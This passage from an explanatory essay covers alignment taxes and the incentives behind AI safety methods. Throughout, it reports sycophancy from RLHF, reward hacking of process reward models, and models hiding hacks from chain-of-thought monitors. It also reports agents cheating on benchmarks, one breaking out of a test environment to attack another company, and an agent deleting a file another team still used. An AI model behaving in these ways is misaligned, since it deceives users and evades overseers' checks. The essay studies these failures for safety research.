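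In a hypothetical example of how this can happen, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20 per cent of the total score, the honest answer leads by 0.74 to 0.66. The flattering answer takes the lead once ratings make up more than a third of the total, and at 50 per cent it is ahead by 0.75 to 0.65.

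Before the release, a small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and relied on the users' reaction. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

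OpenAI changed several things at once, so the ratings may not have been the main cause. But its tests before release had the weakness that critics of RLHF worry about, which is that people can like an answer that is bad for them. OpenAI caught the problem within days because the flattery was obvious, but a subtler fault that users enjoyed might have lasted much longer.

### Process and outcome supervision

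Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, but the method fails for almost every other fraction. Outcome supervision, which grades only the final answer, would still reward it. Process supervision would mark the crossing-out as a mistake because it grades each step.

Process supervision also gives more information about wrong answers. Suppose a model has to solve x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. It writes 5x = 2(3x − 7), then 5x = 6x − 7 instead of 5x = 6x − 14, and concludes that x = 7. Outcome supervision shows only that the answer is wrong, while process supervision also shows that the mistake is in the second step.

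*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compared the two methods at OpenAI. A model based on GPT-4 wrote solutions to difficult maths problems, and contractors labelled the steps as positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first mistake. They produced about 800,000 labels for 75,000 solutions. The researchers mostly gave the contractors convincing wrong solutions, because their time was expensive and obvious mistakes would have taught the model little.

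The researchers used these labels to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct. It scores a solution by multiplying these probabilities. Ten steps at 95 per cent each give a score of 60 per cent, but if one drops to 20 per cent, the score falls to 13 per cent. The researchers also trained an outcome reward model, which learned only from whether final answers were right.

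For each of 500 test problems, the solver wrote up to 1,860 solutions and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. The process reward model picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2 per cent of the problems, well above the outcome reward model's rate. The researchers then tested the models on recent American exams that could not have been in the solver's training data, with 100 solutions for each problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The last column shows the result of picking the most common answer, which needs no reward model.

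| Exam | Problems | Outcome reward model | Process reward model | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9 | 86.7 | 80.0 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9 | 80.0 | 71.7 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8 | 86.7 | 82.2 |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1 | 53.2 | 32.8 |
| All | 234 | 63.8 | 72.9 | 61.3 |

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so this wasn't a fair comparison of the methods. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, using the large process reward model instead of contractors to label them. Process supervision gave better results at every amount of data they tested. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues had found the two methods about equally accurate on easier problems. Lightman and colleagues attributed that result to the smaller amount of feedback in the 2022 study.

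Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax and that this "could lead to increased adoption". They considered it safer because it rewards a model for reasoning in ways that people endorse, whereas a model judged only on outcomes may learn to exploit flaws in how its developers measure success. They added that nobody knew whether the result would hold outside maths.

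But the experiment tested only how well the reward models ranked finished solutions, and did not use their scores to train the solver. Ranking doesn't change what the solver writes, whereas training on the scores can teach it any kind of bad reasoning that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Ranking also takes a lot of compute, since the solver has to write a hundred or more solutions to answer one question.

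### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Guo and colleagues first trained a version called R1-Zero almost entirely by outcome supervision. Simple programs compared its maths answers with the known solutions and ran its code on test cases. Another reward trained it to put its reasoning between set markers, but nothing checked whether the reasoning was sound. R1-Zero's score on the AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

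R1 itself, which had further training, solved 97.3 per cent of the 500 problems from Lightman and colleagues' test in a single attempt. This shows that a developer could get excellent results without paying anyone to label steps. R1's lead doesn't show that outcome supervision is better, however, because R1 started from a newer base model.

DeepSeek tried process reward models, and Guo and colleagues list them among their unsuccessful attempts. One problem was that steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, since models may label steps badly and people can't label enough of them. Finally, the model being trained learns to game the reward model, so the developer has to keep retraining the reward model, which takes computing power and complicates training.

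Guo and colleagues agree that process reward models are good at ranking finished answers, but in large-scale training they found the advantages small compared with the extra computation required. They give no measurements for this, and they say that their failure doesn't prove the method can't work.

A model can learn to game neural outcome reward models as well as process supervision, so DeepSeek avoided both for reasoning tasks. It instead used programs that check the final answer, for example whether it equals 14, and give no credit for confident prose. Tasks such as writing have no definite answer to check, so DeepSeek still used reward models for them, but limited that part of the training because more of it could lead to gaming.

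Instead of using process supervision, DeepSeek could train on a large supply of problems with answers that a program could check. The negative alignment tax of process supervision was measured against the outcome reward model of 2023, so it didn't show that process supervision was better than this alternative.

Theory may also favour learning from outcomes, the cheaper method. IAIFI, an American institute for research on AI and physics, summarises a mathematical result that learning from outcomes is no harder than learning from steps, under standard statistical assumptions. Any gap between the two would then come from weaknesses in the training algorithms. But developers have to use the algorithms that exist, so step labels may still be useful today.

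DeepSeek did accept a small alignment tax elsewhere. R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so the company rewarded R1 for keeping to one language. This slightly reduced R1's performance but made its reasoning easier to read.

### How easily models game step-by-step scores

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) supports DeepSeek's worry about gaming. It describes small models trained on AIME problems using only the scores of publicly available process reward models. The scores rose above 0.9 out of 1, but the models solved fewer than 4 per cent of the problems. Changes in style accounted for about 43 per cent of the gain in score. One reward model encouraged elaborate but faulty reasoning, and another encouraged solutions that avoided mistakes by containing almost nothing.

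This was a harsh test because the solver had only 1.5 billion parameters and was probably too weak for most AIME problems, so it could learn to write convincing solutions more easily than correct ones. A developer could also check the final answer, which would expose solutions like these. But the test shows that good ranking scores are poor evidence that a reward model is safe to train against.

Other work suggests that the problems are getting smaller. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for human labels by using the probabilities that an ordinary language model gives to "correct" and "incorrect" after each step. Solvers trained with the resulting reward model still gamed it sometimes, but less often and less severely than they gamed one trained on human labels. In one case the solver ended up 4 per cent more accurate than when trained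 on checked final answers. If that holds for large models, process supervision could have a negative tax in training as well as in ranking, with a much lower K.

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, warn that outcome supervision can make a model's answers more accurate while making its reasoning less accurate, complete or consistent. They propose a form of process supervision with verifiable steps, which would avoid relying on a reward model's scores.

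### What developers use now

Outcome supervision remains more common than process supervision. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that outcome reward models still largely dominate. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* describes open models that followed DeepSeek's example. Open-Reasoner-Zero used simple rule-based rewards, and the large versions of Qwen 3 used a series of training stages similar to DeepSeek's. The biggest American developers publish less about their training, and some may use process supervision for particular tasks.

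OpenAI, where Lightman and colleagues did their experiment, now has a safety reason not to train a model's reasoning directly. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* explains that a reasoning model learns to treat its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, as private and free from punishment. Staff or other models can then read the chain of thought for signs of cheating. If the developer penalises those signs, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it.

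Google saw signs of this in a small training run that wasn't part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The training put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning, and words related to reward hacking (earning the reward by a shortcut) became 61 per cent rarer. But features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26 per cent more common, and the share of hacks it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of hacks also rose by 26 per cent, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use this example to explain why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

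This is one small run, and penalizing talk of cheating is different from correcting a mistake in algebra. Still, both reward a model for writing reasoning that suits the grader. Developers also find it hard to keep the reasoning out of grading entirely. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that graders could see the reasoning in some of OpenAI's training runs, and that Anthropic had made the same mistake. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which found no clear damage to monitoring.

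Process supervision could make a model's reasoning sounder but also a less reliable guide to what the model is doing, so the safety case for it is less clear than in 2023. Developers who avoid it may be giving up some safety, or safety alone may be a good enough reason to avoid it.

### The argument for seeking negative taxes

Researchers at AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, made the 2024 case for negative alignment taxes. They reasoned that companies will keep building more powerful AI whatever safety researchers prefer, so research should look for safety methods that even a purely selfish company would adopt. Besides process supervision, they gave RLHF as an early, imperfect example and suggested less explored ideas, such as building other people's interests into an AI system's own goals.

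The case for process supervision relied heavily on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which was both more capable than earlier models and better at resisting attempts to make it misbehave. But one reader pointed out that OpenAI had not said whether it used process supervision to train o1. OpenAI later said it had not penalized the model's reasoning during training, which makes o1 a doubtful example.

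Another reader objected that developers can often use such a method for capability alone. For example, an AI agent that predicts the consequences of its actions could check only whether they would work and what they would cost, and not whether they would hurt anyone. Checking for harm as well takes slightly longer, so it has a small positive tax. Likewise, a company using RLHF could tell its raters to ignore harmlessness and would probably lose no capability.

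AE Studio's researchers accepted the point about RLHF-like methods, but said they hoped to find methods that inherently improve both safety and capability. In software, for example, a programmer who uses a parameterised query just to handle names like O'Brien also blocks SQL injection. Nobody has yet shown that an AI training method works like this, and the GPT-4o update suggests that RLHF doesn't.

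Another objection was that a method can improve capability on average without making safe systems easier to build than dangerous ones. Suppose a dangerous system costs $100 million to build and an equally capable safe one costs $130 million. A new alignment method cuts these costs to $80 million and $95 million. The method has a negative tax in that any developer saves money by using it, but the dangerous system is still $15 million cheaper than the safe one.

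AE Studio's researchers agreed that this could happen, but said they wanted methods strong enough to make the safe system the better choice for developers. In the example, the method halves the extra cost of safety, which might persuade some developers to pay it. But it also makes the dangerous system affordable to more developers.

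## What AI developers are rewarded for

A safer method can also go unadopted because the tests that developers compete on penalize the behavior that makes it safer. Language models sometimes make up facts and state them confidently, which researchers call hallucination. One way to reduce it is to have a model answer "I don't know" more often, but most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, count that answer as a mistake. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this scoring helps explain why hallucination persists. The version they published in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), adds an experiment.

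### Why guessing pays

Under plain accuracy scoring, a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. A model with a chance p of being right scores p on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so it does best to guess however unsure it is. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday scores about 1/365 of a point on average.

Now suppose that a wrong answer costs L points. The average score from guessing is

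p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero if p + pL > L, so guessing pays only if

p > L/(1 + L)

The table gives the average score from guessing under different penalties.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 0.2 | −0.6 | −2.2 | −7.0 |
| 60 per cent | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80 per cent | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95 per cent | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
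| **Guessing pays above** | 0 per cent | 50 per cent | 75 per cent | 90 per cent |

A benchmark can get the same effect by giving partial credit for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns nothing, guessing raises a model's expected score only when its answer is more than 75 per cent likely to be right.

The way a test is scored can change which model ranks higher. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6 per cent right and 76.8 per cent wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0 per cent right and 20.8 per cent wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made nearly four times as many mistakes. A penalty of 0.1 points for each mistake would reverse the order. o4-mini's higher accuracy did not seem to reflect greater knowledge, because when both models were instructed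 to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8 per cent right and o4-mini got 20.2 per cent.

Hallucination comes from a model's initial next-word training as well as from scoring. Many facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern that the model could learn. Kalai and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, the hallucination rate at this stage is at least roughly the share of such facts that appear only once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, the model should make up at least about a fifth of them. Later training can reduce the rate, but a developer that wants a high accuracy score has little reason to teach a model to abstain.

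### What the main benchmarks reward

In June 2025 Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". SWE-bench, for example, sets programming problems and gives a broken fix the same score as an admission that the model couldn't find a fix. The tenth, WildBench, has other models grade replies out of ten. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply with some factual errors gets 5 or 6, so a hallucination could still score higher than "I don't know".

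They argue that another specialised hallucination test would therefore do little, because its result would count for less than all the others. They propose changing the main benchmarks so that each question includes the scoring for wrong answers and abstentions, which they call an open rubric. A model could then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

The experiment used a simple way to reduce hallucination. A model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. The table shows the percentages without and with this check, when the questions didn't mention scoring. The percentages of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores and could be off by a point.

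| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Score if a mistake costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 7 → 14 |

The check made every model less accurate but improved its score under the penalty. With open rubrics, it raised every model's score even without the penalty. But in the version without the penalty, the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so the result doesn't show that models can abstain without lowering their scores. The check also takes three requests per question instead of one, so a developer would have to pay for more computing power.

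The table also shows that a penalty can reward the check even if the questions don't state the penalty. Stating it is still useful because different uses call for different penalties. For example, a made-up weight limit for a lift does more harm than a made-up meaning for an acronym. But people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers, so a model also has to judge the stakes without help.

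Kalai and colleagues show that benchmarks reward guessing, but they don't measure how much this affects what companies release. Three of the four researchers have worked at OpenAI, so they may have seen this effect themselves. But OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though abstaining lowered its accuracy score.

Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 is at least one sign of change. It uses a "net score", which adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. One of the four leaderboards stopped updating in 2025, so the same survey might give a different result today. A developer whose models stop guessing before its competitors' models do still falls in any ranking based on accuracy, like a railway that fits new couplers before its neighbours. However, a few organisations run the most influential benchmarks, so changing the scoring would require agreement from far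 fewer people than changing the couplers.

### Agents that cheat on tasks

Accuracy scores can also reward cheating, which makes an AI agent both less safe and less useful. Suppose one agent solves 60 of 100 programming tasks and fools the automatic tests on another 20, while a second agent solves 70 and admits it failed the rest. The benchmark ranks the first agent higher, by 80 to 70, but the second gives a customer ten more working programs. NIST, the American standards agency, found agents that passed tests by cheating, for example by looking up information they weren't supposed to have.

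Cheating can also hurt outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's scorer.

Some developers' agents cheat far more often than others'. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives results for 20 models on 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table combines the tracker's figures with Faisal's.

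| | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8 per cent |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1 per cent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1 per cent each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0 to 19.5 per cent |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1 per cent |
| Four models that anyone can download | 16.6 to 44.1 per cent |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9 per cent |
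| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8 per cent |

The intervals are wide (1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order of the best few models means little. The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance.

### Neglect or difficulty?

One model has a cheating rate of only 0.8 per cent, so someone knows how to prevent cheating. Differences between models from the same company also suggest this. Google's rate is 62.8 per cent for one model and 8.0 per cent for another from its next generation, and Anthropic's fell from 14.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1 per cent for Opus 5.5.

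But the leading companies recently had trouble with cheating too. In July, the Chinese news article *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reported cybersecurity tests of five OpenAI and Anthropic models by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). All five sometimes cheated, from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. These tests were quite different from Gray Swan's, so comparing the figures can't show how much the companies have improved. AISI thinks that cheating depends largely on how developers train a model, and not only on how capable it is, which suggests that developers can reduce it, though this may not be easy.

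Cheating is also hard to detect, so a developer may not know how often a model cheats. AISI treats its own rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor that reads the agents' records may miss some. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can tell for certain when an agent uses one.

Google's other results are evidence that it doesn't neglect safety in general. Its newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something that an agent reads. Google may simply have worked harder on that problem. A smaller developer may also lack OpenAI's money or know-how. Gray Swan's rates don't show what each company tried or what it cost, so we can't use them to tell neglect from difficulty. But they do make it hard to argue that a rate of 50 per cent is unavoidable.

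A low rate of cheating in one setting may not carry over to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents were told that work passing the visible tests would count, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 per cent cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". A company that uses agents in teams therefore can't rely on testing them one at a time.

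Publishing the rates might change what developers work on, as crash ratings did for carmakers. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, which makes it harder to train a model for the test. It sells private evaluations to AI developers but says it pays for the public ones itself. Buyers of AI agents have a strong reason to care about the results because they receive the fake work.

### Which safety measures a developer chooses

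Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a common way to think about safety measures that make an AI less useful. In this model, a developer will give up a limited amount of usefulness for safety, so it picks the measures that give the most safety for each unit of usefulness lost. Researchers can help by inventing measures that lose less usefulness for the same safety, or by persuading the developer to give up more.

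Suppose a company will give up at most 6 per cent of its agents' usefulness for safety. Monitoring the agents reduces usefulness by 2 per cent and prevents 10 incidents a year. A second check on risky actions reduces it by 4 per cent and prevents 12, while a long public safety test before each release reduces it by 6 per cent and prevents 3. The company should choose the first two, which together prevent 22 incidents a year. It should adopt a dominant improvement before any of these, because a dominant improvement doesn't reduce usefulness.

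The model works well for a developer that shares the researchers' concerns but has to keep up with a rival. It also works for a developer that cares less about safety but will make concessions to, for example, valuable employees who threaten to leave, as long as those employees know which measures matter most. They can also check from the inside whether the company keeps its promises.

It works badly when the pressure comes from people who want something else or can't see what the company is doing. If the company in the example mainly wants to satisfy a regulator that can check only whether a public test took place, it will spend its 6 per cent on the test and prevent 3 incidents instead of 22. Redwood Research argues that adoption then depends on how easy a measure is to explain and verify, and on who happens to like it, perhaps more than on its cost. Ontario's rule on reporting checklist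 use had the same weakness.

A law could in principle avoid this by limiting total risk and letting companies decide how to meet the limit. A Redwood Research author doubts that this will happen. The author expects companies to impose something like a 10 or 20 per cent risk of an AI takeover each year, and thinks governments that believed such figures would respond much more drastically than by setting a limit. On this view, such a limit would pass only if official risk assessments were wrong. This is a personal forecast, not a calculation, and the argument about visible measures doesn't depend on it.

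If outside pressure will matter a lot, researchers should favour measures that outsiders can check and that still work when a company applies them half-heartedly. This is one reason Redwood Research likes AI control, which tries to limit the damage an AI system could do even if its goals are bad. Outsiders can test such limits more reliably than a system's goals. One reader of the post worried that AI agents are becoming good enough at hacking to get around many of the cheaper controls.

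### Spending a safety gain on performance

A company can also adopt a safety improvement and end up no safer. Modeling Cooperation, a research group, built an interactive version of a model by Robert Trager and others in which companies compete to build powerful AI. In the model, a company can increase performance by accepting more risk. If a breakthrough makes AI safer, the company can keep the same performance at lower risk or use the gain to build something more powerful. Chromium's engineers made a choice similar to the second, on a small scale, when they took the rewritten QR-code generator out of its sandbox.

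Suppose each unit of performance adds 2 percentage points to the risk of a disaster, and a breakthrough cuts this to 1 point. Competition drives each company to build the most powerful system whose risk it will accept. Performance also has a limit beyond which further gains are too expensive.

| Company | Before the breakthrough | After the breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts 10 per cent risk, limit of 12 units | 5 units, 10 per cent risk | 10 units, 10 per cent risk |
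| Accepts 10 per cent risk, limit of 7 units | 5 units, 10 per cent risk | 7 units, 7 per cent risk |
| Accepts 20 per cent risk, limit of 7 units | 7 units, 14 per cent risk | 7 units, 7 per cent risk |

The first company uses the whole gain to raise performance. The third gets the full benefit of the breakthrough because it was already at its limit. Safety research can therefore help most when companies are reckless, and a small improvement may do nothing for a company that was holding back out of caution. In some versions of the model, total risk rises, but Modeling Cooperation considers the assumptions behind this result very unlikely to hold.

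An improvement that also raises performance reduces the third company's benefit, because it may raise the limit. If the limit rose from 7 units to 9, the company would build a system with a 9 per cent risk. If it rose to 14, the risk would be 14 per cent again. Modeling Cooperation acknowledges that its model leaves out this effect.

Nobody knows how much of a safety gain AI companies would offset by taking more risks. Seat belts and bicycle helmets lead people to take some extra risks, but Modeling Cooperation notes that most such measures keep part of their benefit. The effect could be larger for AI because a company that stays cautious may lose to a rival. A company that delays a model because it isn't safe enough would probably use a safety breakthrough to release it sooner.

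Redwood Research points out that a developer that gets ahead can afford to spend more on safety if each gain in capability is worth less to it than the last. But rivals soon copy most advances, so the lead and the extra spending may not last.

### The gap between known methods and practice

In May 2026, more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff met to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They concluded that many recent AI incidents could have been prevented with existing methods, and that better methods would not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. They described the science of addressing AI-generated sexual abuse images as fairly mature, and adoption as the main obstacle.

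This agreement among people from 13 countries is some evidence that the gap exists. But their summary doesn't include the number of preventable incidents or what preventing them would have required. It is also easier to see how to prevent an incident after it has happened. The same group listed many unsolved problems, such as how to test a model that can tell when it is being tested.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most advanced models. Most such risk management was still voluntary, though a few governments had begun to require parts of it. What companies do can be very different from what they promise in these plans. Bengio and colleagues also report that testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often exploit loopholes in the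 tests, so some of the gap between promises and actions is due to a lack of good methods.

Comparisons between companies are better evidence that some developers leave known methods unused. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, found large differences in how well four leading models' safeguards resisted misuse, and proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that other developers already use. A defence in regular use works well enough for the company using it, but it may still slow a model down or turn away some legitimate customers, so a rival that leaves it out could be avoiding a real drawback.
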